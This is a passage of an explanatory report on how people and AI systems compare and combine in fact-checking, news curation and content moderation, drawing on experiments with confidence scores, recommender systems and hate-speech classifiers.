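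Under the policy that follows from the curve, the organisation gives a case with score x to a person if V(x) is larger than both x and 1 − x. Averaging the largest of these three values over all the statements gives the policy's expected accuracy, which is 75.1% here.

The curve can also help an organisation decide how much to tell people about the cases they receive. Suppose half the statements score 0.4 and half 0.6. If the organisation describes them all as 0.5, people's accuracy is V(0.5). If it reveals the exact scores, their accuracy is the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6), which is at least as high if the curve is convex (bends upwards). The estimated curve was roughly convex, so showing exact scores was best. Showing them might not have been best if confident scores had made people stop checking altogether.

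These predictions assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI arrived at it or what words convey it. If so, one experiment with exact scores is enough to predict how people would do under untried arrangements. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in September 2024 with 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. They had registered the five arrangements in advance in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024).

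| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case, without advice | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 72.5% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the exact probability | 74.9% |

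All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The largest difference was for people without advice, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also a little easier for people.

In this task, when people decided every case, seeing the AI's advice improved their accuracy by 3.5 points but still left them a point below the AI alone. Selective automation, in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, was more accurate than either. Showing people the AI's scores on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confident scores are the most informative, but people don't see them under selective automation, and a score near 0.5 gives them little information. Even a statistical model that combined the AI's probability with each person's own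 assessment was only 75.3% accurate.

This comparison leaves out the time people spend. On a sample of 5,000 statements, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best policy would send 45.5% of cases to people and improve on GPT-4o alone by 2.3 points, or one extra correct answer for about every 20 statements people checked. Participants took roughly 45 seconds per statement, so each extra correct answer would take about 15 minutes of work.

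### What a better model changes

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which could search the web. It was right on 86.4% of the sample. The best policy would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, but the gain over the AI alone would fall to 0.4 percentage points, or one extra correct answer for every 35 checks. If people decided every case with the model's advice, accuracy would drop to 83.0%, more than three points below the AI alone. An organisation that gives people the final say on every case therefore loses more accuracy as the model improves.

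The estimate uses no new participants. It reuses the curve from 2024, so it assumes that people shown a score of 0.5 by Sol would do as well as people shown 0.5 by GPT-4o. That assumption is probably too generous, because a statement that a strong model can't settle with a web search is likely to be hard for a person with a search engine too.

The answer key also had mistakes. When the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If the sample is typical, Sol was wrong on only about 5% of the statements. With a model this accurate, much of the measured disagreement may come from errors in the answer key, and an organisation that doesn't check the key could credit its reviewers with corrections that were really mistakes.

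### Too much confidence in oneself

Participants may have done worse than the AI on the cases it was sure about because they made less effort. They spent 44.6 seconds on a statement with advice and 48.3 seconds without it, and said they had consulted outside sources for 63% of statements with advice and 69% without. In the first experiment, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI's score was 0.5. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lower effort made people's own judgement only 0.1 points less accurate overall, although the loss was 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

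The larger problem was overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. Correcting the weight participants gave to their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the weight they gave to the AI. They gave the AI's advice about the right weight but let their own impressions outweigh it.

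Participants in a lie-detection experiment showed the same belief in their own judgement. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people online to judge ten short accounts of events such as a car accident or a missed deadline. Each account came with a prediction from a fictitious AI system, on a scale from confident "lie" to confident "truth". Some participants learned that the system was 89% accurate, and its predictions matched that figure. The others had a system that was 54% accurate.

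Participants with the better system scored 0.76, when copying its predictions would have scored 0.90. Loconte and colleagues call these figures accuracy in their discussion, but they are areas under the ROC curve. Each is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants with the weaker system scored 0.57 against its 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. Even participants who knew that their system was 89% accurate rated their own performance slightly above the AI's on average, and those who thought most highly of their own performance moved furthest from its predictions.

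People disagreed with the AI most when it confidently predicted a lie. Part of this comes from the scale, because anyone who is unsure and answers near the middle is far from a confident prediction. But that can't explain why they resisted predictions of lying more than predictions of honesty. On a 100-point scale, participants were on average 19 points more trusting than the AI when it predicted a lie, and only 5 points more suspicious when it predicted the truth. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse someone falsely. A moderator may feel a similar reluctance when software recommends removing a post, and some of that caution is useful if wrongful removals do more harm than missed violations.

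The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people understand confidence scores. Loconte and colleagues assigned the scores at random, so a high-confidence prediction was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers. They were wrong to reverse so many predictions, but they lost nothing by ignoring the confidence scores.

### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

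Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015, in experiments where people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on human ones. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than a person. The same researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

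Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made estimates, received advice and could then revise. They moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Experienced forecasters in national security gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy.

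The two findings are compatible because the experiments offered different choices. People tend to prefer an algorithm to a stranger, particularly on questions with a factual answer and before they have seen it fail. They are less keen on it when the alternative is their own opinion or when they have just seen it make a mistake. Both of these conditions apply to a moderator who can override recommendations, since they compare each one with their own view and see the software's errors every day.

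Automation bias is the tendency to accept a recommendation without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People with an automated aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its prompts even when their other instruments showed the prompts were wrong. People are most prone to this bias when they are busy and the system is nearly always right. In moderation, a reviewer who sees only flagged posts can't notice a violation that the software missed.

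One person can show signs of both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Agarwal and colleagues' participants checked less when the AI was confident, as automation bias would predict. Yet they still overruled it too often, which looks like aversion but came mostly from their own overconfidence. People may also use advice only when it suits what they already believe, a possibility researchers have tested with civil servants.

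An organisation can't tell from an acceptance rate alone whether people are accepting bad recommendations or rejecting good ones. Suppose software is right on 90 posts out of 100, and a moderator accepts 90 of its recommendations. If the ten overrides were the software's ten mistakes, every final decision is correct, but if all ten were correct recommendations, accuracy drops to 80%. To distinguish these cases, auditors have to count how often the moderator accepted good and bad recommendations separately.

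### Explanations and feedback

Designers often add explanations to recommendations in the hope that people will know when to trust the software. A spam filter might highlight the suspicious link, show similar past posts, or describe what change would have altered the result. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments on similar tasks, in which people sort cases into classes. AI advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no support, but by only 0.09 over the same kind of advice without an explanation. This second gain was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others.

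*AutoAnalysis* is more favourable to explanations, since it found that people gained more from AI in experiments that included them. However, those experiments may have differed in many other ways from the ones without explanations. Haag's smaller figure is the better guide because it comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to see the advice with or without an explanation.

Explanations may work better when people also find out whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten told participants the correct answers as they went along. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together scored 0.31 below the better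 of the two alone. When people had both, the pair scored 0.30 above, but that estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

The fact-checking experiment suggests that feedback alone is not enough to stop people from putting too much weight on their own judgement. Participants still did so even though they saw the correct answer after every statement, in both the practice rounds and the real task. However, they saw no explanations, and 30 or 40 statements may be too few to learn from. A moderator handles far more cases but may rarely find out which decisions were wrong unless the platform checks a sample and reports back.

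### From paid participants to people at work

Most of this evidence comes from people who did an unfamiliar task for less than an hour, but some comes from professionals at work. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha tested the effect of letting merchants at a car parts seller override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profit on average. They helped with products whose sales were still growing and hurt with mature ones, probably because software has less to learn from when a product's sales history is short. Although the merchants knew their products well, the company would have earned more by limiting their overrides to the newer ones.

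Another reason for companies to keep a person involved is to catch rare, extreme errors. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes software that tracked competitors' prices until a textbook cost $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who saw those prices would have stopped them at once. Such failures are too rare to affect average accuracy much in an experiment with 40 cases per person, so the experiments may undervalue human oversight. But a price floor and ceiling would also have caught both errors, without anyone reviewing ordinary prices.

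Professional experience doesn't guarantee better use of advice. Agarwal and colleagues compare their online participants with the radiologists in an earlier experiment, using a model that estimates how much weight people give to each source of information. If the sources are independent, both weights should be 1. The online participants gave their own information a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8. The radiologists gave their own information a weight of 0.87, close to the ideal, but the AI's only 0.26. Only the ratio of the two weights matters in a yes-or-no decision, and it was 2 to 1 for the online participants and more than 3 to 1 for the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If moderators are like the radiologists, they will underuse recommendations even more than the online participants do, though radiologists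 face much higher stakes on each case.

Results across many studies don't settle the matter. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants, but the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. Moderators' work also differs from the fact-checkers' task. A moderator with 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, more than the fact-checkers used, but must review ten times as many. Fatigue could make moderators accept more recommendations without checking, while knowing the rules well should make their overrides more accurate. Researchers can't measure either effect in a short session with beginners.

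The exact thresholds from the fact-checking experiment are therefore unlikely to suit a moderation team, but a platform can estimate V(x) for its own staff. If moderators already see calibrated scores, the platform needs only their decisions and a reliable set of correct answers to compare them with. It could estimate the curve separately for new and experienced staff, or for the first and last hours of a shift, to see whether practice or fatigue matters. It would also have to keep sending moderators a few of the cases it normally automates, to keep its data on how they handle those cases current.

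## Do editors choose content better than recommender systems?

Recommender systems get more clicks than editors from readers with a long history on a site, but fewer from newcomers. Editors also do better relative to recommender systems on days of surprising news. The best evidence comes from a large experiment on a German news site in 2017 and 2018. But its measure of success was clicks, and editors may have other aims.

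### How a recommender ranks stories

A recommender system is software that chooses or orders items for each user, usually by predicting from past behaviour what that person will click on, play or buy. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly simple one that fills most of the front page of the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten in four steps.

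1. Editors choose the pool of articles that may appear. They place the first four by hand, and three or four more further down.
2. The software gives every other article three scores from 0 to 100: one for recent clicks, one for recency, and one for how often people who saw it on the front page clicked on it. The recency score includes a "news value" that a journalist sets on publication.
3. A fourth score estimates how much one particular subscriber will want the article. The model behind it uses collaborative filtering, which looks for patterns across many people's clicks. An article scores higher for a subscriber if people with similar reading habits have clicked on it.
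4. The software takes a weighted average of the four scores and puts the highest first.

The weights are 0.4 for popularity and 0.2 each for recency, front-page performance and the subscriber's personal score. An article might score 40 for popularity, 80 for recency and 40 for front-page performance. Its total would be 16 + 16 + 8 + 18 = 58 for a subscriber whose personal score for it is 90, and 42 for one whose personal score is 10. The article may therefore appear near the top of one subscriber's front page and far down the other's.

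The personal score depends on past clicks. Aftenposten's model learns only from articles with at least 100 clicks and retrains every three hours, so it has learned nothing about a story published ten minutes ago. An editor can judge that story before anyone has clicked on it, and may know that a court will rule at noon or that a dull-sounding committee vote will decide whether the local hospital closes. The journalist's news value adds a little of this knowledge to the formula.

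### The German homepage experiment

Most published tests of news recommenders compare one algorithm with another, or with a list of the most popular stories. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) compared an algorithm with working editors. The study was done with a German news site that had more than 20 million visitors a month, had no paywall, and earned its income mainly from advertising.

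The experiment ran from December 2017 to May 2018. Each time someone opened the homepage, software randomly chose one of two versions to show. In one, editors had ordered all the articles, and everyone saw the same order. In the other, the first three articles stayed where they were and an algorithm filled the fourth slot. A new visit began when the reader reloaded the homepage or came back after half an hour, so the same person could see both versions on one day. The trial's registration, *The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2019), lists more than 100 million visits and an expected sample of several million people.

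The algorithm used a method that Google engineers had developed for Google News. It estimated how likely the reader was to click on articles in each of many narrow categories, based on the reader's history and what everyone else was reading at the time. It then moved up an article from the most promising category, typically by about ten places. It could choose only from the 80 or so articles that editors had put on the homepage. The experiment therefore tested whether editors or software should fill one prominent slot, and provides little evidence about what would happen if software chose the whole page.

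In a simple comparison of all visits, the algorithm got 1.1% fewer clicks on the fourth slot. When the researchers compared each reader's visits with the same reader's other visits, it got about 4% more. The second comparison leaves out people who visited only once, on whom the algorithm had no data, so the 4% applies only to returning readers. The slot drew about 27 clicks per 1,000 visits, so a 4% gain adds only about one click per 1,000 visits.

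The average combines very different results for new and regular readers. Editors did better with people who had visited up to three times. The algorithm began to pull ahead at about five visits, and by 50 visits it got 18.5% more clicks than the editors' choice. More data made little difference after that, even though some readers had visited more than 1,000 times. The exact crossover is uncertain, because Aeppel's *New Research Examines Algorithms vs Editors* reports that an earlier version of the analysis put it at around ten visits.

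The algorithm also needed recent data. A programming mistake cut it off from new personal data for the first six days of January 2018, and clicks on its choices fell to 11% below the editors'. The drop was smaller for readers with a longer history. Without personal data, the algorithm matched the editors for people who read much the same mix of subjects as everyone else, but it started well behind them for people with unusual tastes.

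Claussen and colleagues ran a separate online experiment with 1,413 people to check whether readers might have clicked more simply because they noticed that the page was personalised. They labelled a randomly chosen story as "Recommended for you" or as the editor's choice, and neither label changed how many people clicked.

### When editors did better

Editors had an advantage when the news was surprising. On days in early 2018 with sudden developments in Germany's coalition talks or gold medals at the Winter Olympics, the algorithm's version drew fewer clicks on politics and sports stories in the fourth slot. This comparison may slightly understate the algorithm's performance, since it may have been showing people other stories they liked. But a broader test counted clicks on any story in the slot, and the algorithm still did significantly worse on the 20% of days when interest in some subject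 was unusually high than on ordinary days.

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Peukert, Sen and Claussen, 2024), the final version of the research, estimates that the best combination of editors and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%. This figure assumes an ideal division of the work, and no reader saw a homepage produced that way. Such a gain would be a case of complementarity, which laboratory experiments have seldom found. *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (Kizielewicz, 2023) reports that experienced editors did better than less experienced ones, and that the researchers advise relying on editors when a platform has no personal data on a reader.

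The money involved is modest. Claussen and colleagues estimated that if the whole site gained as much as the fourth slot, it would get 4.5 million more clicks a month. At typical advertising rates, these would bring in about $18,000, compared with about $7,200 for a data scientist's pay and benefits. But the fourth slot gets only about 3% of the site's clicks, so its gain alone would bring in roughly $550 a month. The case for automation therefore depends on the gain carrying over to the rest of the page.

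### What clicks leave out

The developers built the algorithm to get clicks, and the experiment counted clicks. If the editors were partly trying to do something else, the comparison favours the algorithm. Claussen and colleagues reply that the editors watched their traffic figures closely and worked for a site that relied on advertising. They also show that the subjects editors put on the homepage most often got the most clicks, but this is weak evidence because a place on the homepage itself brings clicks. They accept that if the editors didn't care about clicks at all, the study's estimates would be an upper limit on the value of the data. Any such bias would also make the editors' successes more convincing, because the editors were judged by clicks, which the algorithm was designed to get.

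Clicks can mislead even as a measure of interest. Holzleitner and colleagues describe research on a Japanese news app in which low-quality articles often got many clicks, but readers were less likely to finish them. In a 2010 test on Google News, a better algorithm raised the recommended section's click-through rate (the share of displayed items that people click on) by 30%. The rate for the whole homepage did not rise, so the section had apparently taken clicks from other parts of the page.

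The benefit of personalisation in Aftenposten's own test depends heavily on the statistic used. For 34 days from the end of November 2023, about 58,000 subscribers saw the front page on their phones with or without the personal score. The click-through rate was 14.6% higher with the score, mainly because people scrolled past 11.7% fewer articles. Clicks per person rose by only 1.2%, or about one extra click for every seven subscribers over the month. Holzleitner and colleagues think readers found what they wanted sooner, which fits the slight rise in the time they spent on each article. About 1.5% of clicks ended almost at once in both groups, so the personalised stories don't seem to have worked like clickbait, and Aftenposten kept the system.

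That test compared two algorithms, so it can't show whether the software was better than an editor. It also left out new subscribers, the readers the German editors did best with. Neither newspaper asked people a week later whether they were glad they had read what they clicked on.

### A wider or narrower range of reading

The two experiments seem to disagree about diversity. On the German site, personalisation narrowed what people read. Claussen and colleagues measured this with an index used for market concentration, which adds up the squares of each subject's share of a reader's clicks. Someone who clicks only on sport scores 1, and someone who divides their clicks equally among four subjects scores 0.25. For the fourth slot, the average was already about 0.75, and the algorithm raised it by 6%. The effect grew as people visited more often and was stronger for those who had read narrowly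 before the experiment.

At Aftenposten, personalisation seemed to widen the range of articles subscribers read. Those with the personal score collectively saw 245 different articles a day and clicked on 229, while the other group saw 142 and clicked on 128. Clicks in the personalised group were also spread slightly more evenly across the paper's sections.

Most of this disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. The German figure describes individual readers, while these Norwegian figures describe about 28,000 people together. If software shows sports fans only sport and politics fans only politics, the group will read a balanced mix even though no single reader does. So Aftenposten's results show that more articles found an audience, but not that each subscriber read about more subjects. The newspaper did measure, per person, the share of clicks that went to the most popular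 fifth of articles. That share fell from 87.6% to 84.0%, so subscribers still mostly read the same big stories.

A newspaper that wants its less popular reporting to find readers should be pleased with the Norwegian figures, but one that wants every reader to come across politics should worry about the German ones. Holzleitner and colleagues say that without editorial rules, personalisation could leave readers with no shared picture of the news. Aftenposten limits the personal score to 20% of the total partly so that people don't miss big stories outside their usual interests.

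### Can software rank stories by importance?

Some developers already design recommenders for more than clicks. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a ten-day test in 2019 with about 1,100 readers of a Dutch financial newspaper. The developers changed the algorithm to favour recent articles because the editors valued a fast-changing selection. Readers got fresher and more varied recommendations, with no significant loss of accuracy.

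Importance is harder to define than freshness. A publisher's ordering of stories partly reflects its judgement of their importance, but personalisation can discard that ordering. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes POPROX, a personalised newsletter that takes its articles from the Associated Press. The newsletter benefits from the agency's decisions about what to publish, but it can't fully rely on the agency's decisions about what should lead, because software picks a separate list for each reader.

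Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) could apply editors' values directly. They work at the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-seven experienced editors rated 30 articles for depth of analysis, relevance across borders, attention to under-reported communities, and constructive approaches to shared problems. Eight LLMs then rated the same articles from written instructions. The two best models chose four of the editors' top five articles, and the others chose two or three. Five articles picked at random would include fewer than one of the editors' top five on average.

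The result is promising, but the test was small and all eight models are now well out of date. The editors also disagreed considerably. On attention to under-reported communities, one gave an average score of 0.18 and another 3.2, on a scale that went up to 5. The top five articles came from the editors' average ratings, and Mel and Noir don't report how many of them a typical editor would have chosen alone. An LLM might therefore agree with the group more closely than many of the editors do. The test ended with the ratings, and nobody has yet shown what happens when readers get a page ordered this way.

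LLMs can also write the text that readers use to decide what to open. In August 2026, *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* (Tani, 2026) reported that the newspaper was showing a small group of visitors a search page with AI-written summaries of its stories. According to The Next Web's *The New York Times is testing AI summaries on readers*, the paper had never before tested showing readers text that no editor had approved, and its editorial union objected that the tool broke the paper's own AI standards. No results have been published yet. *AI in the Newsroom*, a registered trial at a regional newspaper, randomly assigns readers to articles written by journalists, by LLMs or by both together, and is due to run until August 2027.

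Clicks are an especially poor way to judge summaries, because a good summary may answer the reader's question and leave no need to click. In a field experiment on a video platform, *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* found that summaries giving the main facts reduced views of both science videos and humanities and history videos. Summaries that held back key details increased engagement with humanities and history videos but reduced it for science videos. A platform that chose summaries by views alone would drop the factual ones, even if people had learned what they wanted to know from them. In two experiments on simulated social media, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) similarly found that AI summaries led people to write better comments but lowered engagement (*AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*).

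By contrast, Majid reports in *Swedish daily Aftonbladet finds people spend longer on articles with AI-generated summaries* that reading time went up in an early trial of the summaries at the newspaper. But readers chose whether to open them, so those who did may have been more interested to begin with.

### Facebook Trending without its editors

Facebook launched Trending in 2014 to show people which news topics were popular on the site. One algorithm found topics that were suddenly getting attention, editors checked them and wrote short descriptions, and another algorithm chose which approved topics to show each user. In 2016, critics accused the editors of political bias. According to Facebook's *Search FYI*, the company investigated and found no evidence of systematic bias. In August, Facebook nevertheless automated more of the process, saying this would let it cover more topics in more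 countries and leave its staff with fewer individual decisions.

Hoaxes soon got through after Facebook fired the human editors of its Trending list, including one about a Fox News presenter. The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* describes an audit of four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September 2016. It found five trending stories that were clearly fake and three that were badly inaccurate. One, from a site called Faking News, described magical features of the new iPhone. The true number was probably higher, because Facebook personalised the list and the reporters saw only part of it. But they had no similar count from before the editors were fired, so the audit can't show how much worse Trending had become.

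After the editors left, the engineers who replaced them still reviewed topics, but under much weaker instructions. Editors had to verify a topic independently, while the engineers had to accept any topic that came with three recent articles from any source, or with one article and five related posts. Facebook said that the hoax about the presenter had met these conditions. The reviewers may have followed their rule correctly and still let the hoax through, because the rule required only that enough people had repeated a story, and nobody had to check whether it was true. The case is therefore better evidence about removing an accuracy check than about editors versus algorithms in general.

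In January 2017, Facebook changed its Trending algorithm to take into account how many publishers were covering a topic. Cathcart (2017) explains in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* that a single popular post could previously make a topic trend. Facebook also stopped personalising the list so that people wouldn't miss important topics outside their interests. Both changes made Trending more like an ordinary front page, and the first used publishers' editorial decisions as a substitute for Facebook's own.

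Facebook closed Trending in June 2018. In *Removing Trending From Facebook*, Hardiman (2018) says that people had found it less and less useful and that it accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers. The company did not link this decline to the loss of the editors, and people were also moving to mobile phones and video.

### Playlists made by editors and algorithms

Since 2017, Spotify has combined editors and algorithms in playlists that its *Humans + Machines* calls "algotorial". Spotify says that for playlists such as Songs to Sing in the Shower, editors choose a large pool of tracks and software selects from it for each listener. An editor can judge whether a song suits the shower, which is hard for software to learn when a track is new and has few plays. The algorithm can then predict which of the suitable songs a particular person will like. Aftenposten divides the work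 similarly when its editors choose the pool of articles.

Hypebot's *Spotify Adds Personalization To Curated Playlists and That's Great News For Artists* quotes a Spotify test in which personalising editors' playlists raised the number of artists featured by 30% and the number of songs listeners discovered by 35%. The first gain is almost automatic, because playlists that differ between listeners have room for more artists. After discovering a song this way, 80% more listeners looked it up later to play it again, and the average number of times a listener saved a track rose by 66%. Going back to a song on purpose is better evidence of lasting satisfaction than letting it play once. However, these are Spotify's figures for its own product, reported without the test's size or design.

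The test also can't show how much of the benefit came from the editors, because it compared personalised playlists with editors' playlists that were the same for everyone. To find out, Spotify would have to add a test in which the algorithm chose from the whole catalogue. Spotify's editors also rely on data as well as their own judgement. *Playlists and the datafication of music formatting* explains that they use software to track how each playlist performs and who is listening, and that these data strongly influence which songs they add, move or replace, even on a handmade playlist like RapCaviar.

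## Do moderators judge posts more accurately than automated systems?

Professional moderators were more accurate than AI in the most detailed public comparison, but that comparison tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Meta says its newest AI systems make fewer mistakes than its human reviewers, although it has published too little for outsiders to check. Both results depend on what counts as a correct decision. Nobody can count hatefulness the way a news site counts clicks, so researchers and platforms usually call a decision correct if experienced reviewers would have made it.

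### Reviewers as the standard

Suppose two reviewers each judge 90% of posts correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82%, the 81% they both get right plus the 1% they both get wrong. If a platform scores everyone against one reviewer's labels, the other reviewer will score 82%, and a moderator who never makes a mistake will score only 90%. A classifier that has learned to imitate the reviewer who wrote the labels could score higher than both the other reviewer and the perfect moderator.

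A classifier can score higher than a moderator who judges posts better, because developers often train classifiers on human labels. If a team routinely labels a reclaimed slur (an insult that the group it targets now uses about itself) as abuse, a classifier trained on those labels will copy the mistake. When accuracy is measured against the same team's labels, the classifier will score higher on these posts than a moderator who understands the slur.

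Real reviewers can disagree even more than the two in this example. *Multi3Hate* (2024) compared how people in different countries label the same memes. On average, the labels from two countries matched on 74% of the memes, and the lowest match was 67%, between the United States and India. Better training might reduce careless errors, but it can't remove real differences in what people find hateful.

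Disagreement between people also affects how well software appears to perform. In *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021), which used 5,000 tweets, the models' performance depended directly on how far the human labellers agreed, so some of the errors in such tests are disputes about the label. Software doesn't provide a neutral standard either. Fasching and Lelkes gave seven AI systems 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people and found that the systems judged them inconsistently, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. A platform that replaced one of these systems with another would change some of its decisions even if its rules stayed the same.

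### The same comments judged by software, moderators and users

Barnoy compared how software, professional moderators and users judged ten real comments from the news portal AOL, without treating any of the three as the standard. There were two comments in each of five categories: violence, doxxing (exposing someone's private details), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. OpenWeb, the company that runs the comment sections, supplied its software's initial decision on each comment and a professional moderator's final one. The 863 users said whether they would keep or remove each comment, giving 8,588 decisions.

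The software approved seven of the ten comments and the moderators approved five. They made the same decision on six, which is only slightly better than the average of five expected if each had picked that many comments at random. They disagreed on both hate-speech comments. The software approved one that a moderator blocked and held back one that a moderator approved, so it wasn't simply more lenient about hate speech. Users were also divided, as 58% would have kept the comment that the moderator blocked and 50% would have kept the other.

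Users' decisions matched the software's 65% of the time and the moderators' 54%. More than half of that gap arises because users and the software both published most comments, so they would have agreed about 56% of the time by chance, compared with 50% for users and moderators. Many users who disagreed with the moderators may have seen the same problem in a comment. In 35% of their decisions to keep a comment, users said it was toxic or uncivil, but not enough to justify removing it.

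The ten comments are too few to show how the three groups differ on hate speech in general. Only one moderator decided on each comment. The software had already sorted the comments, so the moderators' decisions may not have been fully independent of it. Users saw each comment without the article or the rest of the conversation. OpenWeb ran the survey and paid some research expenses, though Barnoy analysed the data independently.

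Barnoy's results show how much measured accuracy depends on whose judgements are treated as correct, but not who was most accurate. The software scores 60% when the moderators' judgements are the standard. When the users' judgements are the standard, it scores 65% and the moderators score 54%. Barnoy warns against choosing either standard automatically because moderators, unlike users, have to apply a company's rules and manage its legal risks.

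### Agreement on easy and hard posts

A larger experiment shows where people and AI are likely to agree. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) compared 1,854 American adults with six reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out steps before answering. Each person saw a hate-speech policy resembling that of X (formerly Twitter) and chose which post in each of 15 pairs was more likely to break it. The posts were artificial and varied in slurs, topic, author, replies and number of likes. The models then judged the same pairs.

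When the two posts differed most in offensiveness, the models chose the same one as the person in 84% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. On the 20% of pairs that each model reasoned about longest, agreement fell to between 51% and 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. People also found similar cases difficult. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning.

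The pairs had no correct answer, so low agreement on the hard ones doesn't mean that the models got them wrong. Only one person judged each pair, so Davidson couldn't measure how often two people would have agreed. If two people would agree on only 57% of the hard pairs, a model that agrees with a person 57% of the time does as well as another person would. Judging pairs also differs from ordinary moderation, where a reviewer usually decides about one post at a time.

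Three of the models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4) were among the strongest available in 2025. The others were smaller models that anyone can download, two of them released in spring 2026. In an earlier paper on the same human participants, *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson found that larger models without this kind of reasoning could also use context much as people did, although biases remained. A platform could use the length of a model's reasoning to select posts for human review, but Davidson's results don't show that the reviewer's answer would be better than the model's.

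### Professional reviewers and six AI models

The comparison by Levi and colleagues, who tested video screening for advertisers, does have a set of correct answers. All four researchers work for Zefr, a company that sells such screening. Their conclusion that companies should combine reviewers with AI suits Zefr's business. These are the results for the 1,500 videos, some of which involved drugs, violence or children's content:

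| Decider | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

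The best models found about as many unsuitable videos as the reviewers did, but wrongly flagged more suitable ones. The table implies that Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged about 23% of the suitable videos, while the reviewers flagged about 2%. This difference matters more on a real platform than F1 suggests, because 55% of the test videos were unsuitable. If only 100 out of 10,000 videos were unsuitable and the error rates stayed the same, the reviewers would find 97 of them and wrongly flag about 240 others, while Gemini would find 98 and wrongly flag about 2,250. Real error rates would probably be lower for both, since a video picked at random is usually easier to classify than one from a test about drugs or war.

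The test also favours the reviewers, since the answer key came mainly from their own labels. If a reviewer made a mistake that nobody caught, a model that classified the video correctly was marked wrong.

Zefr hasn't published a repeat with newer models. A better model could reduce the false alarms that caused most of the gap. But a larger model from the same generation wouldn't have closed the gap, since GPT-4o scored slightly lower than GPT-4o mini and cost 17 times as much.

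### Meta's tests of newer systems

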